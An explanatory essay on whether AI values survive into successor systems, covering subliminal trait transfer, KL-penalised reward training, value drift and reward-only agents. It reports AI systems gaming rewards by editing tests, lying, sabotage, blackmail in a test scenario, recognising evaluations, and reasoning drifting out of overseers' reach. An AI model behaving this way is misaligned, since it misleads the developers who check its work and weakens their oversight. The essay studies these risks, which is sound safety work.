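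They also concluded that it works only if teacher and student begin as the same model, and they had a mathematical reason. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose both models begin with weights θ, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it a love of cats. On number prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the original's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. The student starts at θ and learns to match the teacher's outputs. If training minimises the squared error, the student's first step is

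step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The product of this step with Δ shows whether the student is moving in the same direction as the teacher did:

Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so whatever the prompts are about, the student never moves away from the teacher's change and normally moves towards it. In the same network, the same change of weights produces the same love of cats. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so nothing guarantees that its step is related to Δ.

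In the number experiment, the teacher's preference comes from a prompt rather than a change of weights, so the argument applies only loosely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits better. The prompt acts much like a direction added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns to reproduce that direction. A direction taken from one model helps predict that model's own outputs more reliably than those of other models, which fits the earlier point that a persona vector's coordinates are meaningful only in the network they came from.

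Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty prompt; the original model's rate was 8.9%. They concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Feng and colleagues dispute this because they found that students could also acquire a preference when all their weights were trained, though this took far more number lists. With about 26,000 lists, a student trained this way named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest LoRA addition.

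A trait learned from numbers can even affect pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student with such a trait as the text encoder of an image generator, the part that turns a written request into numbers. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often. The trait carried over because the student's weights became part of the new system.

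### Which traits reach a different base model

The most relevant case for a change of paradigm is a student that starts from a different model than its teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that had learned to count letters in words passed some of that skill to a copy of the original Qwen model, which reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 26.6% for a control student. When the student was Nemotron, a different base model, it reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was capable of learning the skill, since it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

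Tang and colleagues tested the condition more systematically and found that hidden transfer can occur between different base models, but is usually much weaker. They trained small models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any student in the control group, and their median rise in the probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points. When one came from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, which has a different architecture, only 14% of the students beat every control, and their median rise was 2.5 points.

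In soft-label distillation, a favourite animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, which complicates this result. But the preference was not very well hidden, because the teacher assigns some probability to animal names at each position even when a text mentions no animals, and the student is trained on those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in one set of tests, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

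Another apparent exception also involves meaning. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which an AI judge detected the preference, but the remaining answers still influenced student models from other families. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading those answers, so the filter had missed it.

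A teacher model can also influence a student without writing any of its training text. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing collection of paired answers and measured how much a biasing prompt increased a model's preference for the better answer in each pair. Training on the pairs with the largest increases passed the bias on, including to models from other families. Chat models that help choose a successor's training text may therefore influence the successor even if people wrote every word.

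If these results hold for larger systems, a value that a chat model states, explains or acts on in its text can pass to a new base model that learns from that text, as it did in the Mistral experiment. A disposition that appears only as a statistical pattern in unrelated text will mostly not transfer. This makes hidden flaws in a teacher model less worrying, but it also means that good traits have to be visible in the text to carry over. Most everyday answers show very little about whether an assistant would be honest when honesty had bad consequences. To pass that trait on, a developer would need text in which an AI is tempted to be dishonest and resists, like the documents that Tice and colleagues added.

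### Imitating text and reading it for information

The Pangolin experiment worked because the network that learned facts about Pangolin also produced Pangolin's words, an arrangement peculiar to language models. Learning that Pangolin responds in German made German more probable in Pangolin's replies. Those replies were the model's behaviour, so no further step was needed to turn the fact into a motive.

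A planner could instead read the same sentences to improve its predictions, then choose whichever action scores best on a goal that its developers specified separately. It would learn to expect German from Pangolin, but it wouldn't start speaking German unless that helped with its goal. Text about honesty would teach it that people value honesty and resent being deceived. But knowing what people care about doesn't by itself make a system care about it, so the planner could use this knowledge either to keep their trust or to deceive them more skilfully.

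A system therefore inherits values from text when two conditions hold: it is trained to produce what a person or an AI assistant would have written, and its actions come from that output. Chat models meet both conditions, and so would a text-diffusion assistant trained from scratch. An agent that reads a game's manual only to get a higher score meets neither. All the experiments described here used systems trained to imitate text, so the conclusion about planners and score-seeking agents is inferred from how such agents work.

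A company that trains a system to imitate text may pass on some of Claude's character, even if it has no interest in that character. If it pretrains on web text from 2026 or later, the data will probably include Anthropic's constitution, arguments about it and conversations that users have posted. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being turned off. But the data would also include stories and news reports about AIs that misbehave, and unless the company intervened, nobody would have chosen how much of each kind of text the system learned from.

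Many possible designs fall between imitation and reading. For example, one part of a system might learn to predict text while another, trained by reward, decides what to do. The first part would be able to imitate an honest assistant, among many other characters, and the second might or might not use that character.

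## Heavier reinforcement learning on top of a language model

Most leading AI systems already combine imitation of human text with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), this kind of reinforcement learning has driven most of the recent rapid improvement in language models. If developers keep expanding it, the first transformative AI could be developed directly from a chat model but learn most of its behaviour from reward, with no obvious point at which the chat model's values stopped mattering.

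### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers usually try to keep the model close to its starting point while they train it by reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a common form of the quantity that training increases:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a prompt and y is the answer the model writes. R(x, y) is the reward, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y when given x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm is positive when the model has become more likely to write y than it was at the start.

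E means the average over prompts and over the answers the model writes. The logarithm averaged this way is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted and is zero only if the two models behave identically. The objective is therefore expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

The model that scores best on this objective gives each answer to a prompt the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a larger multiplier for answers that earn a reward. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for whole patterns of reasoning.

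An invented example shows how this can affect a model's character. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 10% of its attempts, cheats to pass the tests in 1%, and fails in the rest. On a harder task, it also cheats in 1% of attempts but solves the task honestly in only 0.01%. The table shows how the best-scoring model behaves at different values of β.

| β | Easier task: honest solutions | Easier task: cheats | Harder task: honest solutions | Harder task: cheats |
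|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 23% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 9.1% | 1% | 99% |

As β falls, the failures disappear. The ratio of honest solutions to cheats stays the same, because both pass the tests and get the same multiplier. The easier task has ten honest solutions for every cheat, so the model ends up mostly honest, while the harder task has a hundred cheats for every honest solution, so the model ends up cheating almost every time. The danger to character therefore depends on the tasks as well as on β, and is greatest when a developer pushes hard for reward on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly but can sometimes cheat on.

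Real training normally stops well short of this theoretical best. It also uses one set of weights for all tasks rather than treating each separately, so a model that learns to cheat on hard tasks may start cheating on easy ones.

### Byrnes's estimate of what pretraining contributes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models still get nearly all their competence from imitating people. He illustrates this with an example that he calls "somewhat-made-up". A prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof, and the chance of a correct answer rises at each stage of training:

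- With random weights, it is 10^−50.
- After pretraining, it is 0.1%.
- After preference training, it is 1%.
- After training on verifiable rewards, it is 30%.

We can compare the stages in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

pretraining: log₂(10^−3 / 10^−50) ≈ 156.1 bits

preference training: log₂(10^−2 / 10^−3) ≈ 3.3 bits

verifiable rewards: log₂(0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 4.9 bits

Pretraining supplies 156.1 of 164.4 bits, or about 95%. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly favours some of the behaviour patterns pretraining already produced, and rarely builds new ones. He adds that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Preference training uses far less computing power than pretraining, and training on verifiable rewards uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few weight updates.

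The weight measurements mostly support his view. Qin and colleagues found that further pretraining changed a model's weights far more than post-training had. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mukherjee and colleagues suggesting that preference training may affect only small subnetworks of a model.

But a small share of the bits can determine a model's character. In this example, preference training and verifiable rewards together supply 8.2 bits, a factor of 300, which is enough to make a disposition that appears in one attempt in 300 nearly universal. Most of the 156 bits from pretraining specify what an honest and a dishonest mathematician have in common, such as grammar, notation and knowing which theorems are relevant. Choosing between the two characters takes few bits by comparison. The sevenfold reduction in misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues got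 from transcripts with ethical reasoning amounts to less than 3 bits.

So the 95% figure is a reasonable guess about where the model's ability comes from, but it is weak evidence about whose values the model ends up with. Pretraining still determines which characters are available and how common each is initially. Selecting for a disposition takes about 20 bits if it starts at one in a million and about three if it starts at one in ten.

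Byrnes himself doesn't think the small share makes post-training harmless. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three parts: nice behaviour that would stay nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Preference training removes most of the third part. It can't separate the first two because they look the same to whoever is judging, so their ratio stays as pretraining left it. He thinks that ratio is favourable because people who behave nicely in internet text seldom turn out to be plotting something.

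Verifiable rewards select for success by any means. Byrnes expects them to enlarge the treacherous part and shrink the other two, partly on theoretical grounds and partly because heavy users report that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. He describes an "exchange rate" between the competence a model gains and the character it loses. Fixing faulty training tasks should improve the rate, but he doesn't know whether developers can add competence without any loss of character.

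Under this objective, if honest and treacherous dispositions pass the automatic check equally often, a verifiable reward multiplies both by the same amount, so their ratio doesn't change. Byrnes's argument holds only if the treacherous disposition passes more often. That is plausible for long tasks on a real computer, where an agent willing to do anything has more ways to succeed, but much less plausible for a sealed mathematics problem with one correct answer. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many training tasks reward bad conduct, which developers can measure and partly control.

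### Value drift across post-training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' opinions through post-training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions, five times each, on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched human judgments on 92% of a sample.

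Supervised fine-tuning moved the models' opinions quickly, even with data that wasn't meant to teach values. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chat model, a small Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive. In each case the model moved towards the most common position in its training data, which was neutral in 72% of the relevant WildChat answers and supportive in 67% of the Alpaca ones.

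Preference training then changed the models' values less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal to none, but some of the changes they measured were larger than that. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO, a common algorithm, and by 27 under another. They suspected that the better and worse answers in ordinary preference data usually differ in tone or length, and seldom in values. So they had another model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on those pairs.

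PPO, which includes the KL penalty, still moved support for immigration by only 0 to 2 points. DPO, an algorithm that learns directly from the pairs, raised it by 53 points when the preferred answers supported immigration. Lowering β let the model drift further under PPO, as expected from the objective. Views on immigration are opinions rather than character, and a model could change them without becoming less honest. But the experiment shows that the same data can change a model's values very little or a lot, depending on the training method.

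Results from much larger models are similar. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and compared them with the released versions. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a programming task where the model could cheat on a timing script. The team also examined the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

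The two kinds of model behaved very similarly. For Gemini, at least, reinforcement learning seems to have had little effect on character, good or bad. The team warns against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

Supervised fine-tuning may be a good stage for instilling values, but it can also introduce unwanted traits. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team discusses removing "rollouts", which are recorded outputs of a model, from the fine-tuning data. If some of those outputs came from earlier models that had already been through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning could pass on the effects of that training indirectly. The team also finds that filtering works surprisingly badly. They examine three traits that Gemini shows after fine-tuning alone and that other models do not show: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived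 test scenario.

### What verifiable rewards do to refusals

Cho and colleagues tested verifiable rewards on their own, which neither the opinion study nor the Gemini comparison did. They gave about 1,400 harmful or contentious prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after the models were trained by reward on mathematics or code, either by them or by others. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. In two models that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it rose by an average of 25 points.

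Cho and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards maintain safety on average, but the models differed. Much of the improvement comes from a mathematics model that had few refusals to lose, since it began by answering 63% of the largest set of prompts harmfully. The most relevant case is the 32-billion-weight assistant, which had already learned to refuse. Its rate of harmful answers on that set of 1,000 prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, though it stayed about level on the four smaller sets. This increase is modest, and much smaller than the rise to 50% in one of the fine-tuned models, but it came from a short course of training on school mathematics.

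They also offer a proof. If a pattern of reasoning's chance of success is statistically independent of its chance of being safe, then the best-scoring model is exactly as safe as the starting model. If the two are related, the change in safety can't exceed

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here g is a pattern's chance of success, s is its chance of being safe, and the covariance and average are taken over the starting model's behaviour. The proof is valid given its assumptions, but one of them, independence, is what is in dispute. Independence seems reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for an agent that can pass a test by rewriting it. The proof also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores the possibility that learning one task changes how a model behaves on another.

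These models probably changed so little because training was brief and stopped early. The KL penalty doesn't explain it, because Cho and colleagues set β at only 0.0001 to 0.001, which would allow an enormous drift. Even at 0.001, the objective would allow the weight on a rewarded answer to grow by a factor of e^1000. Developers who train for much longer can't count on their models changing so little.

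According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), researchers working on verifiable rewards have focused on average task performance and paid little attention to how models respond when the system prompt changes their persona. If a chat model's values belong to the Assistant character, as the persona account holds, that response is one of the first things to test.

Reward can also change the language in which a model reasons. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains them to reproduce written examples of such working, which keeps them close to ordinary language. A verifiable reward scores only the final answer, so the working can change in any way that doesn't lower the score. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* describes the working of leading models as increasingly non-standard, ungrammatical and occasionally illegible. In one of its examples,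 the model's terms differ in meaning as well as style from ordinary usage. A KL penalty limits this drift, but only in proportion to its coefficient β.

People read a model's reasoning partly to check whether it is planning to cheat, and they can't do that if they no longer understand it. A constitution also depends on shared meanings. If "honest" comes to mean something slightly different in the model's reasoning, the model could keep citing the constitution while following a different rule.

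### When cheating earns the reward

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by editing a test so that a broken program passes. The immediate harm is that the model cheats at programming. If the persona account is right, there is a worse risk that the model will also lie or sabotage in situations unrelated to code, much as training on insecure code led to broader bad behaviour.

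That broader change did not appear when the prompts asked for insecure code, and researchers have turned this exception into a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when the model goes into use. A model that cheats in training is then following instructions, so its cheating is weaker evidence about its character. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Tan and colleagues found that the method can stop training on a narrow bad behaviour from producing broad misbehaviour, and Azarbal and colleagues found that using it during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking.

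The post also lists the method's limits. Prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly tend to protect against it better, but the relationship is noisy, so developers may struggle to choose a good prompt in advance. In some cases, more passes over the training data weakened the effect, which is a poor sign for heavier reinforcement learning. The developer also has to know roughly which kind of cheating to ask for, which gets harder as models find new ways to cheat.

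Changing the tasks is a more direct fix. In the invented programming example, a test that catches 99% of the cheats would reduce successful cheating on the harder task from 1% of attempts to 0.01%, the same rate as honest solutions. After training at a very low β, the model would then cheat in half its successful attempts instead of 99%. Even a very good check leaves a lot of cheating on tasks that the model can rarely do honestly. Dropping those tasks might protect character better, but they are the ones that would teach the model the most.

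### The evidence from Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's recent models are a practical example of this, though the effects of reinforcement learning are hard to separate from those of other changes. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 is also much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Anthropic extended the tests to longer tasks, scenarios based on real incidents and tasks that are impossible to complete. The impossible tasks are especially useful because an agent can appear to complete them only by cheating.

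Other results were worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, when the model worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so its lower refusal rate may partly reflect a general shift towards helpfulness. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse.

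A model can therefore keep some of its values through heavier training and lose others. Opus 5.5 was better than the previous version at staying within its instructions but worse at refusing some harmful ones. Anyone estimating whether "character" survives heavier training has to specify which part of character they mean.

Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. That conclusion combines several lines of evidence, and the one about training is weaker. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat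 unlikely" that the training processes it used produced unknown pervasive misalignment.

The report gives some reasons why tests might miss a problem. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Outside scrutiny has also been limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's written report, so they could look for flaws in its argument but couldn't check the model itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

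### Reasoning models trained with "zero" human data

Some reasoning models with "zero" in their names were built from language models already pretrained on an enormous amount of human text. The "zero" refers to the absence of human examples in the later training. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, without first being trained on written examples of reasoning. Absolute Zero also has the model generate the problems it trains on. Both differ from [agents that learn only from reward](#), which have no such pretraining.

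A "zero" model lacks the chat model's character because its developers skip the stage that would have put it there. In Cho and colleagues' results, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 26% of the largest set of harmful prompts, and to 28% after training by reward on mathematics. The version that Alibaba had post-trained as an assistant did so for 14%. Reward training left the base model's rate of harmful answers roughly unchanged, and nothing in the mathematics problems could teach it to refuse. A developer who wants to give values to a model built this way has to put them into the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, or add them after the reward stage.

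### Learning after release

A continually learning assistant's character might hold after release, depending on what drives the changes in its weights.

Using the assistant's own output as training data does not by itself move it in any direction. Suppose the model writes a great many answers and then trains on all of them, unfiltered. Each answer y pushes the weights towards making y more likely, and the model writes y with probability π(y), so the average push is

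Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The pushes cancel because the probabilities add up to 1. Any drift must therefore come from new outside information or from whatever selects some answers over others. If the selection favours answers that customers liked or that completed a task, those preferences gradually shape the assistant's character, whether or not anyone meant them to.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose each round of learning includes a KL penalty, but measures drift from the previous round's model. Every round then multiplies the probability of a rewarded answer by exp(R/β), and after n rounds the total multiplier is

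exp(R/β)^n = exp(nR/β)

A hundred cautious rounds at β = 20 have the same effect as one aggressive round at β = 0.2. On the harder programming task, the first round would raise cheating from 1% to 1.05%, which few tests would detect. The rate would be 60% after 100 rounds and 99% after 400. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every round.

Measuring drift from the original model prevents this accumulation, because the penalty grows as the model moves away. But the penalty also hinders useful learning, because it doesn't distinguish between new knowledge and new values. An assistant that has spent a year on a company's unpublished research should say things to which its original version would have assigned very low probability.

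The developer could instead repeat the character training periodically. There is a fair case for this, since people keep learning all their lives and usually interpret new experiences through values they already have, which often strengthens those values. An assistant might likewise check a proposed update against its constitution before accepting it.

Character training relies on what the network learned from human text. In that text, a character who sincerely promises to be honest usually goes on to be honest, so describing an honest assistant helps to produce one. If years of reinforcement learning weakened that connection, character training would have less effect when it was most needed. Changes in what a model's words mean, which have already been seen in reasoning models, would weaken the connection further. A frozen copy of the original model could act as a judge, but a system trained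 hard enough against a fixed judge would probably learn to exploit its mistakes.

Byrnes expects open-ended learning of this kind to create severe problems in the brain-like systems that he thinks will replace language models. Developers of language models have at least one partial safeguard, which is to keep mixing human text into the updates, as the SIMA Team did to preserve their game agent's ability to converse. This might also preserve the link between describing a virtue and showing it, though a model can still talk fluently about honesty long after it has stopped being honest.

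## Agents that learn only from reward

The "zero" reasoning models still start from a network pretrained on human text. Some researchers want to remove this pretraining too, and train an agent from random weights using only its own experience and a reward. Such an agent would never have learned to produce what a person would write, and it would have no human characters for post-training to select from. If developers build the first transformative AI this way, it will get nothing from a chat model's weights or from text written for models to imitate. This possibility is the strongest argument that none of the values given to chat models would survive.

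### How an actor-critic agent learns

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. The most capable designs have four parts:

- The reward function turns what happens into a number, r.
- The policy, or actor, chooses an action in each situation.
- The value estimate, or critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a situation.
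- The world model predicts what each possible action would lead to.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the critic has to indicate sooner whether the agent is making progress. A common way to train it is temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates an error and corrects its estimate:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

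V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ

V(s) is the critic's estimate for s, and α sets the size of the correction. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when the outcome is better than the critic predicted.

Suppose a robot goes along a hallway to a door and delivers a parcel there, which earns a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, with a learning rate α of 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The first run raises the estimate for the door to 0.5 and leaves the hallway at zero. On the second run, moving from the hallway to the door earns no reward, but it raises the estimate for the hallway to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many runs the estimates approach 1 for the door and 0.9 for the hallway, as value spreads backwards from the reward to the situations that lead to it.

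The same error trains the actor:

θ ← θ + η·δ·∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's weights, π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and η is a small positive number. Actions become more likely when they turn out better than expected and less likely when they turn out worse.

The agent trains its world model by comparing predictions with what actually happens. It can then try out a plan of n steps without acting, and score it:

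r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + γⁿ·V(sₙ)

The rewards in this sum are predictions, and the last term is the critic's estimate of how good a situation the plan would leave the agent in.

In these equations, the developer expresses what they want only through r. The developer also chooses the environment and settings such as γ, which affect how the agent learns to earn r. Anything the agent learned about human morality would be in its world model.

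### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known system that learned without human examples. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had first trained on games between strong human players, but AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, Go or shogi, and learned by playing against itself.

Its network had two outputs: a probability for each legal move and a prediction v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero used the rules as a perfect world model and explored 800 possible continuations, guided by both outputs. It recorded how often the search had tried each move, as a set of proportions π. When the game ended with result z, it adjusted the network to reduce

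(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first part trains the critic to predict who will win. The second trains the actor to prefer the moves that the search preferred. Since the search usually chose better moves than the network alone, each round of training gave the next search a better starting point. AlphaZero waited for the final result instead of learning from its next estimate, so it didn't use the temporal-difference update, but the division of labour between actor and critic is the same.

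After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. DeepMind had tested self-play against learning from humans more directly with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, by training one network on expert human games and another by self-play. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human experts' moves, but within a day it was beating the network that had learned from them. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play.

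Self-play also avoids the long wait for a first reward that makes builders reuse old weights, because one player wins at Go even when both play randomly. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the games remain informative. Few real tasks come with an equally matched opponent, and fewer still have a reward as precise as winning a game. Silver and Sutton accept that systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. In 2019, a later DeepMind system, MuZero, learned its own world model instead of receiving the rules, but the score still had to be supplied.

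### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind to build a general version of those systems. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Four of the six people who have since joined as cofounders came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game *StarCraft II*.

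The British government has invested too. Its fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also gives start-ups such as Ineffable access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its infrastructure, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, has the plainest description of the method. They describe a "superlearner" that acquires everything from its own experience, in a world built to teach it, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics, and then go further. If it worked as they describe, it would learn even its words without human writing. But investors have an incentive to describe the company's ambition as boldly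 as they can, and these announcements contain much more about its money and staff than about how anyone would write the reward function.

Richard Sutton is pursuing the same general idea with Khurram Javed at Oak Lab. In 2025 Sutton described a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which an agent learns everything while it is running. An option is a skill that lasts for many steps, such as walking to a door. The agent learns to predict where each skill will take it so that it can plan with skills instead of single movements. The design does not require a store of human text.

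### Rewards grounded in the world

Silver and Sutton argue that human data teaches an AI but also limits it, because a record of what people already know can't include new theorems or technologies. Human judges limit it too, because they can't reward a strategy they don't recognise as good. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, pursuing goals that may take months or years.

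They say "predominantly", which leaves room for human data. One of their examples, the mathematical system AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. They also allow an agent to use a language model in its planning. A system that fits their description could therefore inherit something from a chat model, unlike one that fits Huang and Lin's.

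Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measured consequences. A health assistant might earn reward when its user's resting heart rate improves, and a language tutor when its student does well in an exam. People can also supply these signals. Silver and Sutton call it a grounded reward when someone eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, but not when an expert rates the recipe in advance.

One fixed signal would make a poor general assistant, so they suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. It could be a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and chooses which signals matter. In the simplest version,

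r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement, such as hours of sleep or steps walked, and each w is its importance. If the user asks to get fitter, the network gives weight to sleep, steps and heart rate. If the user later becomes dissatisfied, the weights change. The system thus learns at two levels: the agent tries to increase r, while the reward function adjusts w to increase the user's satisfaction. A little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning.

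Silver and Sutton also want agents to shed mistaken human ideas. They point out that an AI that imitated human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. Only contact with the world allowed people to correct such theories. This is a good argument about beliefs, but it doesn't carry over to values. An agent can learn from an experiment that a theory of motion is false, but it can't learn from heart rates or exam results that deceiving people is wrong, unless someone has arranged for deception to reduce its reward.

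They acknowledge that autonomous agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret. But they expect people to be able to correct a bad reward function step by step, and they think slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

### Byrnes's argument about knowledge and motives

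In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will be a reinforcement learner. He expects a kind he calls "brain-like AGI", which *Foom & Doom 2* defines as AI that can do what people and societies do, such as invent science from nothing, using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. It would not be a simulation of anyone's brain, and it need not have human drives. He describes it as a not-yet-invented form of actor-critic learning with a world model, and thinks it would be more like MuZero than a chat model.

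His argument for a reset has five premises:

1. **Competence needs an explanation.** Random actions don't build companies or found sciences. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), says that only two explanations work in practice: the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.
2. **Imitation turns observations into behaviour.** This is how the model in the Pangolin experiment came to answer in German. Human decency comes along with human competence because the same text contains both.
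3. **A reward learner gains only facts from watching people.** Suppose it sees Ahmed standing in a queue. It learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get some. It has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream.
4. **Its motives therefore come from reward.** If nothing in the reward function makes kindness or honesty worthwhile in itself, the agent will be kind or honest only when that helps it to get something else.
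5. **Nobody knows how to write a reward function that produces decency.** Such a function has to be a program that works on signals, and every obvious candidate leaves room for an agent to satisfy the program in ways its author would hate.

People do pick up motives by watching others, which seems at first to contradict the third premise. Byrnes replies that people have innate social drives that make fitting in rewarding. Even then, they are selective about whom they copy. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, and less likely after seeing a person they despise do it. A person's brain, unlike a language model, has no direct way to turn what it hears into what it says.

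Byrnes concludes from these premises that the agent would by default be a ruthless sociopath that cooperates only while it benefits from doing so. But if the third and fourth premises are true, values are fully reset even if the agent turns out well, because a reward-only agent inherits no motives from a chat model. A team in 2036 might write an excellent reward function and produce a decent agent without using anything that Anthropic or OpenAI decided in 2026.

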